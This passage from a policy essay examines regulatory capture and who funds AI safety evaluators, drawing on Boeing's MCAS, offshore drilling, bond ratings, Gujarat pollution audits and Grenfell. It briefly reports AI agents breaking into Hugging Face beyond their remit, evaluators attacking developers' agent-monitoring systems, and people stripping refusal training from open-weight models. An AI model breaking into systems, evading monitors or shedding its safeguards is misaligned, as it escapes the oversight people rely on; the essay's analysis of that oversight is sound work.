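The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. If the FAA had treated MCAS as a new function, the agency might have required simulator training for pilots. CBS News reported that this could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part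 of an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed.

Later, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing had no obligation to tell the FAA about the test, and did not. In 2016 an authorized representative asked Boeing colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. He did not tell the FAA either, because no rule required him to. Both problems contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

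In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some FAA engineers objected to how Boeing protected a rudder cable on the MAX and to its lightning-protection design for the 787, but their managers sided with Boeing both times. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 56% of employees in the certification service thought that outsiders had too much influence on the agency and that this was affecting safety.

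The committee's staff called this regulatory capture, and the case fits Carpenter and Moss's strict definition better than most. Congress had given the FAA a clear public purpose, its managers overruled their experts on more than one aircraft, and the staff found that they did so at Boeing's behest. But Democratic staff wrote the report, and the FAA disputed its broader criticism. Good Morning America reported that Stephen Dickson, the agency's head, denied that the certification system was broken but conceded that it could improve.

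Capture is also an incomplete explanation. Part of the failure was concealment, since Boeing never showed FAA officials a simulator result. Delegation had not made flying generally dangerous, either. The FAA calculated that the death rate in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over the 20 years before the crashes, while manufacturers were doing much of the checking. The more specific mistake was to let Boeing's employees judge a new, safety-critical system without requiring them to report their doubts to the FAA. AI developers also do most of their own safety testing, but no federal agency has the authority to take over that work, as the FAA can with aircraft manufacturers.

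### The Minerals Management Service before Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the US Department of the Interior created in 1982, enforced safety rules on offshore oil rigs. It also sold drilling leases and collected royalties on the oil. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, a presidential commission found that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" that conflicted with its duty to keep drilling safe.

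An MMS official who delayed a well for a safety check also delayed the royalties from it. The royalties were reliable and easy to count, but nobody could tell how many accidents a delay had prevented. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said the conflict had consistently led to "revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

The agency was also short of money and expertise. Its funding stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to ARCUS's summary of the findings. ARCUS is an Arctic research consortium. Graham told reporters that the regulators had been "consistently outmatched" (KUNC, 2011). Such an agency has to rely on the industry's knowledge. ThinkProgress, a left-leaning outlet, noted that the American Petroleum Institute lobbied for offshore drilling while its committees wrote technical safety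 standards.

The evidence of capture is weaker for the MMS than for the FAA, although commentators often cite the MMS as a captured agency. Its strongest motive to favour drilling was the government's own income, and these findings do not show that oil companies arranged for one agency to both collect that income and regulate drilling. The commission also traced the immediate causes of the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, as Rusch noted in a summary for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. A stronger regulator might have caught those mistakes.

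After the spill, the Interior Department separated safety, leasing and revenue collection. Graham and his co-chairman William Reilly thought this did not go far enough, because the new divisions still reported to the same senior official. Separation matters for AI too, because governments want safe models and also want their own companies to lead the world. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that in 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but officials charged with promoting innovation have a reason to hope they find nothing serious.

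### Safety rules that raise rivals' costs

So far the companies have wanted weaker oversight. But as Stigler argued, a large company can also gain from strict rules if they hurt its rivals more.

Suppose a new rule on audits and reporting costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half and probably close. If the start-ups would otherwise have taken $100 million a year in profit from the large developer, the rule leaves that developer $80 million a year better off. The developer would have a reason to lobby for the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

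A company can get the same advantage from a rule that copies its existing practices, because only its competitors have to change. It can also support a requirement that a rival's type of product cannot meet. Open-weight models are vulnerable to such requirements. Their developers publish the models' weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. A developer that offers its model only through its own servers can watch for misuse and cut users off, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A rule that required every developer to monitor users would in effect ban open weights.

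Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports the accusation that leading developers are using safety in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, which cost less than their own. A September 2026 Mozilla report put open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, called the companies' request for slower development "very suspicious timing". Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, warned against letting them form "a safety cartel".

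The dispute over open weights is partly about facts. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, described how people remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests and share the altered version. Supporters of open weights reply that such models help security researchers understand how AI behaves. Flick found that plausible but thought the harm outweighed the benefit. If she is right, rules that burden open-weight developers could be justified even though they help OpenAI. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so keeping a model closed does not necessarily make it safe.

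Defenders of the leading developers can point out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties only to the largest frontier developers, so the compliance costs fall on incumbents rather than start-ups. This answers the simple version of the charge that regulation shields incumbents from competition. The exemption does less to protect a growing company about to cross the threshold, and the argument does not cover other measures, such as restrictions on foreign models.

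The companies have also opposed rules that might have protected them from competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Only three of Wei's interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One argued that training runs costing a billion dollars already keep newcomers out, so companies don't need regulation to do so. Another said that developers had not yet commercialised their products enough to be creating barriers to competition. Cheap open-weight rivals have since weakened the first argument, and the second is also much weaker now.

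Those who accuse others of capture may have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some accusations that seemed to benefit the accuser, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun worked at the time for Meta, which was giving away the weights of its models.

Von Thun, one of the two critics in Tom's Hardware, thinks many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", while Loke, the other, sees a mixture of safety concerns and commercial anxiety. A company's motives are therefore a poor guide to whether a rule is good. It is more useful to ask whether the rule would reduce a specific danger, and whether a cheaper version would protect the public equally well. A requirement to test AI models for help with biological weapons could be justified on both counts, even if OpenAI had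 drafted it. A flat licence fee for every developer could probably be replaced with something cheaper without reducing protection.

### A new public agency, and the danger of political control

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States has built up a "regulatory debt" by stretching old laws to cover new technologies. Congress responded to computerised records with narrow privacy laws, including one that protects video rental histories because a reporter had obtained a Supreme Court nominee's. Ramzanali and Lenhart think a law covering only a few frontier developers would add to the debt, because AI also depends on data brokers, cloud computing and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. They therefore want an expert agency that covers all of these. An agency this broad would attract lobbying from more industries, but no single industry could easily dominate it.

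The histories of the FAA and the MMS suggest what such an agency would need. The oil spill commission wanted a more independent safety office that paid enough to attract first-rate technical staff. Penalties also have to be large enough to matter to the companies. In 2015, Boeing settled 13 FAA enforcement investigations for an initial $12 million, after making more than $80 billion in gross profit during the years when most of the violations took place.

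Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse for reports on risks in frontier AI, with safeguards against capture that would also suit a full agency. Officials would have to wait before joining an AI company. They would also disclose private meetings, so the public would not have to rely on a leak to learn of a draft bill like Anthropic's. Panels that write rules would include people from outside the industry, and the agency would employ its own machine-learning experts to check companies' claims. But a long waiting period discourages the experts the agency most needs to recruit, unless it pays them well enough to stay.

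An agency strong enough to resist the companies could also be used for political ends. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, force them to work with intelligence services, demand secret access to their models or punish those out of favour. The government already has considerable leverage. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. That restriction also ended informally within weeks. The security concerns may have been sound, but outsiders had little information to judge them by. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute.

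To limit such abuse, Mehta proposes that the law restrict how officials may use reported data and penalise other uses. Companies would not hand over model weights or users' data, and they could challenge important decisions in court. An oversight board with seats for developers and civil society would publish reports on how officials used the data. The agency's powers would expire unless the legislature renewed them.

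Some of these protections would give companies new ways to weaken oversight. Developers on the oversight board could press for leniency, lawsuits could delay an urgent order, and lobbyists could use each renewal vote to weaken the agency or let it lapse. The limits on data are the safest of these protections because they restrain officials without giving companies a say in safety decisions. Court review is worth the risk of delay if the agency can block a dangerous release while the case proceeds. Expiry dates are riskier because a company that wanted no regulator would only need to keep Congress from renewing the agency.

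## How the source of money changes a safety check

A private evaluator is easier for a developer to influence than a government agency is, because the developer pays the evaluator and can hire a different one next time. Lobbying an agency can take years and still fail. The White House Accord lets developers choose their evaluators, and most plans for licensed verifiers would do the same. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them (AI Frontiers, *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*).

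### The client-pays problem

In this invented example, an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and finds a serious fault in the developer's new model. The evaluator thinks an adverse report carries a 50% risk of losing the developer's work for five years. That work is worth $10 million, so the expected loss is $5 million. The evaluator could avoid this loss by writing a clean report instead. If outsiders find out one false report in ten, the penalty for being caught has to exceed $50 million to make an honest report more profitable than a false one.

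In general, the penalty for dishonesty must exceed the amount an evaluator expects to lose by being honest, divided by the chance that dishonesty is discovered. If honesty is expected to cost the evaluator $5 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty must exceed $50 million, which a small evaluator could never pay. If the evaluator owns only $3 million, heavier fines do little even if discovery is certain, because it can't lose more than it owns, and that is less than the expected cost of honesty.

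Two other changes would help more. If someone re-checked the evaluator's work and caught half of all false reports, the necessary penalty would fall to $10 million. If someone other than the developer chose and paid the evaluator, the $5 million loss would disappear, and a small penalty would be enough.

The example probably overstates the temptation, because an evaluator that loses a client also saves the cost of serving it. If the work costs $1.6 million a year, the evaluator loses only $400,000 in annual profit, and the necessary penalty drops to $10 million even without re-checks. The example also leaves out conscience and the value of a reputation for honesty. But clients who want an easy test will look for an evaluator with a reputation for leniency. Non-profit status changes little, because the staff still need to be paid.

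### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors used to pay the rating agencies. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

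In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The higher ratings reduced the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

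Anything that made bonds in general safer should have raised both agencies' ratings, so the comparison with Moody's rules out many other explanations. It doesn't rule out that issuers may tell an agency more when they pay it, but better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, and S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit. The study measured how high the ratings were, not how accurate they were, so S&P could have been too strict before 1974.

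The 2008 financial crisis provided evidence about the accuracy of ratings paid for by the companies whose products are rated. Banks had bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them, and a bank that disliked one agency's view could take the deal to another. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. In 2015, S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle federal and state lawsuits over its ratings, far more than any small evaluator could pay.

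Client payment was only one cause. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. Former Moody's employees testified that the company began pushing staff to focus on revenue and market share after it went public. If they were right, pressure came from the owners as well as the clients, which somewhat supports the case for non-profit evaluators.

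A comparison within one credit rating agency helps to separate honest mistakes from those influenced by commercial interests. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of complex debt securities. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. So at least some people in the agency could see the risks more clearly than its published ratings suggested.

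### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what would happen if auditors no longer depended on the firms they audited. Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and reported to the state regulator.

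The scheme already had strict rules on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify those who cheated, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

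The sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the average price that other factories reported paying.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
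- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory was not paying them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

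The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories reduced theirs the most. They had good reason to, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations and could cut off a factory's electricity.

Because the researchers introduced all the parts together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, better-paid auditors can still take bribes, and re-checks do little if the factory can still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it. Random assignment also fails if the fee does not cover the cost of the work.

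The evidence from Gujarat is the best available that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make them more honest, but AI differs from factory pollution in two ways. A second technician can measure the same chimney and expect a similar result, but two skilled teams testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack may disagree because one found a better way to prompt it. A re-check will therefore not always show whether an evaluator was dishonest or unlucky. Gujarat also had a regulator that punished violations. If AI developers expect no penalty for a bad result, more honest reports may not make them behave any better.

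### Certification before the Grenfell Tower fire

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people after spreading through the building's new cladding. The public inquiry's final report (2024) found that the manufacturers of the cladding and insulation had been systematically dishonest. It also strongly criticised the organisations that tested and certified their products.

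The British Board of Agrément (BBA) sold certificates that builders relied on to judge whether a product was suitable. In 2008 it certified the cladding panels that contractors later fixed to Grenfell Tower. The manufacturer, Arconic, had not disclosed a test in which one version of the panel burned very badly, and the certificate did not distinguish that version from a safer one. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and investigating their products rigorously.

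In 2014 the Building Research Establishment (BRE) ran a large-scale fire test on a wall that contained insulation made by Celotex and had fire-resisting boards at critical points. The wall passed, but BRE's report did not mention the boards. Here too, the inquiry saw a wish to accommodate existing customers at the expense of rigour.

Neither organisation had private shareholders. The BBA was a company limited by guarantee, a form that British non-profits often use, and a charity had owned BRE since the government privatised it in 1997. A ban on paying profits to owners did not protect the public when income depended on satisfying manufacturers. Fees were not the only cause, because the inquiry also found deception by manufacturers and incompetence among certifiers. An incompetent evaluator could miss a danger even if a charity paid for the work.

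The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator take over certifying products. The government agreed to a single regulator but declined to give it that task, arguing that a body that both certified products and enforced the rules would have its own conflict of interest.

### Donations and research grants

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need clients' fees, but its donors may have their own interests in the results. In the best-known example, American tobacco companies set up a research committee in January 1954, soon after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. The companies hired a respected geneticist, Clarence Cook Little, to direct its research, and a board of outside scientists reviewed the grants.

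Over four decades, the council gave hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers, many of them at leading universities. Much of the work was on topics such as heredity and the basic biology of cancer, and did little to test whether smoking caused disease. The companies' lawyers also selected "special projects" that could help in court. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had used the council to keep up a false controversy about smoking.

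The council was a non-profit. Most of its grantees did not have to falsify anything to be useful to the companies, which could point to the research and claim that the question was still open. A donor can therefore influence a field just by choosing which questions to fund.

Medicine provides more systematic evidence. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies, covered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored research on drugs and devices with other research. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Yet they were no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random, and were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

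Standard quality checks would therefore have missed the difference. A sponsor can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival, choose the outcome on which the drug looks best, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work, which would explain part of the difference without any bias. An AI developer can make similar choices if it pays for an evaluation. It could fund careful tests for a danger its model clearly does not pose, and nothing in the published report would be false.

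### Who funds AI evaluators

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that most AI evaluators are non-profits and that nobody has settled how to fund them. METR, Transluce, Redwood Research and the biosecurity group SecureBio are non-profits. Accenture, which Anthropic has hired, is a publicly traded consulting company, and Goodfire, which now works with OpenAI, is a venture-backed start-up.

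METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's founder, Barnes, linked the refusal of developers' money to the organisation's independence in an online post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also turns down gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction.

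METR has still raised large sums. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from donors brought together by a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few other organisations could expect to do the same, because METR is unusually prominent and raised the money in a year of alarming incidents.

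The companies still give METR access to their models and large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for use. METR needs the access more than the tokens, since more donations could pay for tokens but could not buy access to an unreleased model. In the invented example, an unpaid evaluator would risk losing the chance to do its job instead of $5 million in fees.

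Other evaluators seem to feel this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote laws on AI auditors, said evaluators had told her that they "have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported the remark without naming the evaluators. METR has still published unwelcome results. In 2026 its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, working with a colleague from Redwood on OpenAI's, and reported new vulnerabilities at both companies.

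#### Donors with stakes in AI companies

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that refusing developers' money is not enough. Bak-Coleman traced the links between AI companies and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all of them. He asks whether people would trust a group that evaluated oil companies if BP's and Shell's investors had paid for it.

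Some of METR's supporters fit this description. It lists Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. That does not establish what either man owns today, or that either has tried to influence METR.

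Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $10 million a year and owns $500 million of shares in a developer. A damaging report that cut the share price by 5% would cost the donor $25 million, more than it gives the evaluator in two years. Even without a threat from the donor, an evaluator that knew about the shares might decide to study a different company.

Bak-Coleman anticipated the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. These donors can no longer gain personally, but the charity can give away more money when the shares rise. Alexander Berger, chief executive of the foundation Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this is a projection and that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood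 Research with a $36 million grant. Redwood was one of the two organisations OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the market value of AI companies. This dependence is a risk for evaluators with one dominant donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch, a non-profit that measures AI progress, about $26 million in 2026, most of it in a single grant. A fall in AI shares could reduce such grants just when investors and the public most want to know what went wrong.

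People involved in the forum replied to Bak-Coleman by pointing to AEF-1, the forum's written conditions for independent evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the main ones. The developer under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman answered that the rules let donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosure, and that they do not expressly stop a developer from controlling an evaluator that assesses its rival. He also found gaps in the rules on evaluators' staff.

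METR can partly answer the charge about donors because it relies on a wide range of them, so perhaps no single donor could threaten it. But many could still have a financial interest in the same few companies, and METR's rule against gifts from developers' employees, as worded, does not cover investors. Many of these donors give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, which would make them want tough evaluations. A donor could easily have both this fear and a financial interest, and an outsider cannot tell which is stronger.

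Bak-Coleman says his point is about structure, not anyone's intentions, and he does not identify a METR finding that a donor changed. His evidence therefore falls well short of showing capture, but it makes a good case for disclosure, which would be easy. Evaluators could ask large donors to declare their holdings in AI companies, then publish the answers with each report.

#### Evaluators with investors

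Commercial evaluators have raised larger sums, some from developers. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for this work but considers pooled or government funding better.

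A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can say it does not depend on Anthropic, because $200 million a year would be a tiny part of its revenue of around $70 billion. But Faculty's evaluation staff may depend heavily on this one client. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership to train some 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's Claude models. A report that Claude was unsafe could damage that business too.

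Arthur Andersen was in a similar position as auditor of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it was supposed to be checking the company's accounts (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

The largest temptation for a start-up may be the chance to sell itself to the company it assesses. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, as one of its four embedded assessors, along with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

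The refusal is evidence in Goodfire's favour. Still, an evaluator's owners might hope for another offer, and the fees for a few months of testing hardly matter compared with $5 billion. Nobody can buy METR in this way, so its legal form protects it from a sale much better than it would from client pressure.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's April 2025 funding round. If it has kept its shares, it partly owns a company that is assessing OpenAI, its main competitor. That would give Goodfire a reason to be harsh towards OpenAI, while the hope of a sale to OpenAI would give it a reason to be gentle. Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements do not establish that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

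### Other ways to pay for evaluation

The proposals to end this dependence differ in who supplies the money, who chooses the evaluator, and whether a developer can refuse to take part. Even an evaluator that charges nothing is less independent if the developer chose it. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, mentions experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI select their own reviewers.

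#### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and each assessor would have to switch to assessing another company after a set period. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

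An evaluator paid in this way could criticise a developer without losing that developer's fees. For the same reason, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money. She compares the present system with the bond-rating business before 2008.

But the developers would still be paying as a group. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can stop paying, and several companies could threaten to leave together. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, convene the founding members and provide the first money. That would get the fund started quickly, but it would also let the companies help shape the body that chooses their assessors.

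#### Random assignment

Random assignment deals more directly with the problem of developers choosing their own evaluators. A developer could not pick a lenient evaluator, and an evaluator would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. Congress considered a similar system for bond ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities, but the final law replaced this with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never introduced the system.

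Assigning auditors at random works best when they are interchangeable. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and they all measured the same pollutants. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, and they have different expertise. A random draw could send Goodfire, which specialises in the internal workings of models, to judge a biological-weapons risk that SecureBio understands much better. Each speciality would need its own lottery, and some may have only one or two competent organisations. The assignments would also need legal force, because a developer could otherwise refuse an evaluator it had not chosen.

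#### Public grants

Government grants would free evaluators from relying on developers or wealthy donors for money. METR already receives some public money through its contract with the European AI Office and a grant from Britain's AI Security Institute. A government can also pay for work that no client or donor wants, such as repeating another evaluator's tests.

An evaluator funded by a government would need to satisfy that government. A ministry that wants its country's AI companies to succeed could decline to renew a grant after an unfavorable report, so the evaluator would have the same incentive to please the ministry as it would to please a paying company. Grants from several countries would reduce this danger. So would long grants, because they come up for renewal less often. Public budgets are also uncertain, and AI evaluators could easily end up as short of money as the offshore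 drilling regulator was.

#### A levy

A levy is a compulsory charge on developers, set by law. A developer could not stop paying after a bad report, as it could with a voluntary fund, and the income could grow with the industry. The United States already uses levies for oversight in other fields. After Enron, Congress created a non-profit board to supervise the auditors of listed companies, and those companies must fund it.

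That reform did not remove the original conflict, because each listed company still hires and pays its own auditor. As Duflo and colleagues note, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. A levy on AI developers would have the same weakness if it paid only for a supervisor and developers still chose their evaluators.

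A levy can also give the industry a regular chance to bargain. American drug companies pay fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates the terms with the industry. The speed of reviews is one of the main terms. A levy without an expiry date would avoid these talks, but legislators would need to set the rate by a formula so that inflation did not cut the evaluators' income.

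#### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes instead that developers be required to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a danger would have to pay the victims out of its own capital, so it would want an accurate assessment. It could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. The insurer might still hire an outside evaluator, but the evaluator would then work for a company that loses money if a report wrongly finds a system safe.

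Insurance reverses the incentive in the client-pays example without relying on anyone's public spirit. It works well for ordinary harms that occur often enough for insurers to learn from their claims. The catastrophes that most worry AI safety researchers are harder to insure because there are no past losses from which to set a price. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks could be systemic and global, so claims might arrive from around the world at once. They also think the law would have to assign responsibility for AI harms clearly before insurance could work.

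The insurer's capital sets another limit. Suppose the hypothetical developer from earlier, whose model had a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, buys a policy that pays out at most $2 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $20 million, so the premium would reflect 0.4% of the expected damage. The insurer would have little reason to care whether the damage might be $5 billion or $500 billion.

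The United States makes nuclear reactor owners share the cost of a major accident. Each plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress would decide who pays. A similar rule would give AI developers a financial reason to worry about each other's safety. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, and a catastrophe caused by one could also reduce the value of the others just when they had to pay.

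## How access, staffing and publication terms limit outside evaluators

Even with steady funding, evaluators would depend on developers, because a developer owns the model, keeps its training records and employs the people who could explain both. Evaluators need the developer's permission for access to any of these, and the developer can set conditions on what they examine, whom they question, how long they stay and what they publish.

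### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

Several people involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in have described how it went, from the first negotiations to the published report. OpenAI agreed to let METR study why its agents had behaved as they did, but staff disagreed about the scope, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

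OpenAI made Korbak its main technical contact. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and contracted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to help read the logs. Greenblatt had publicly called for an investigation, so OpenAI evidently did not insist on a lenient team.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. This was too little time to read all the material themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". More days on site would have let people read more of the logs, but would not have solved another problem Greenblatt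 raised, that researchers lack good methods for understanding many agents working together.

OpenAI then reviewed the draft. According to the Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine, relaying Reuters, the company changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public details, but the researchers maintained that their main conclusions had survived. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to those conclusions, except where they say so. That assurance covers missing facts better than changes of emphasis, because a reader can see a blacked-out sentence but can't see that an alarming finding has moved from the first page to the tenth.

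OpenAI also decided whether METR would return. It invited METR back in November, for a narrower job than METR had proposed. METR wanted to survey misbehaviour broadly and to analyse internal incidents like the Hugging Face one, but OpenAI offered it work on a single large training run.

### Why unpaid evaluators still depend on developers

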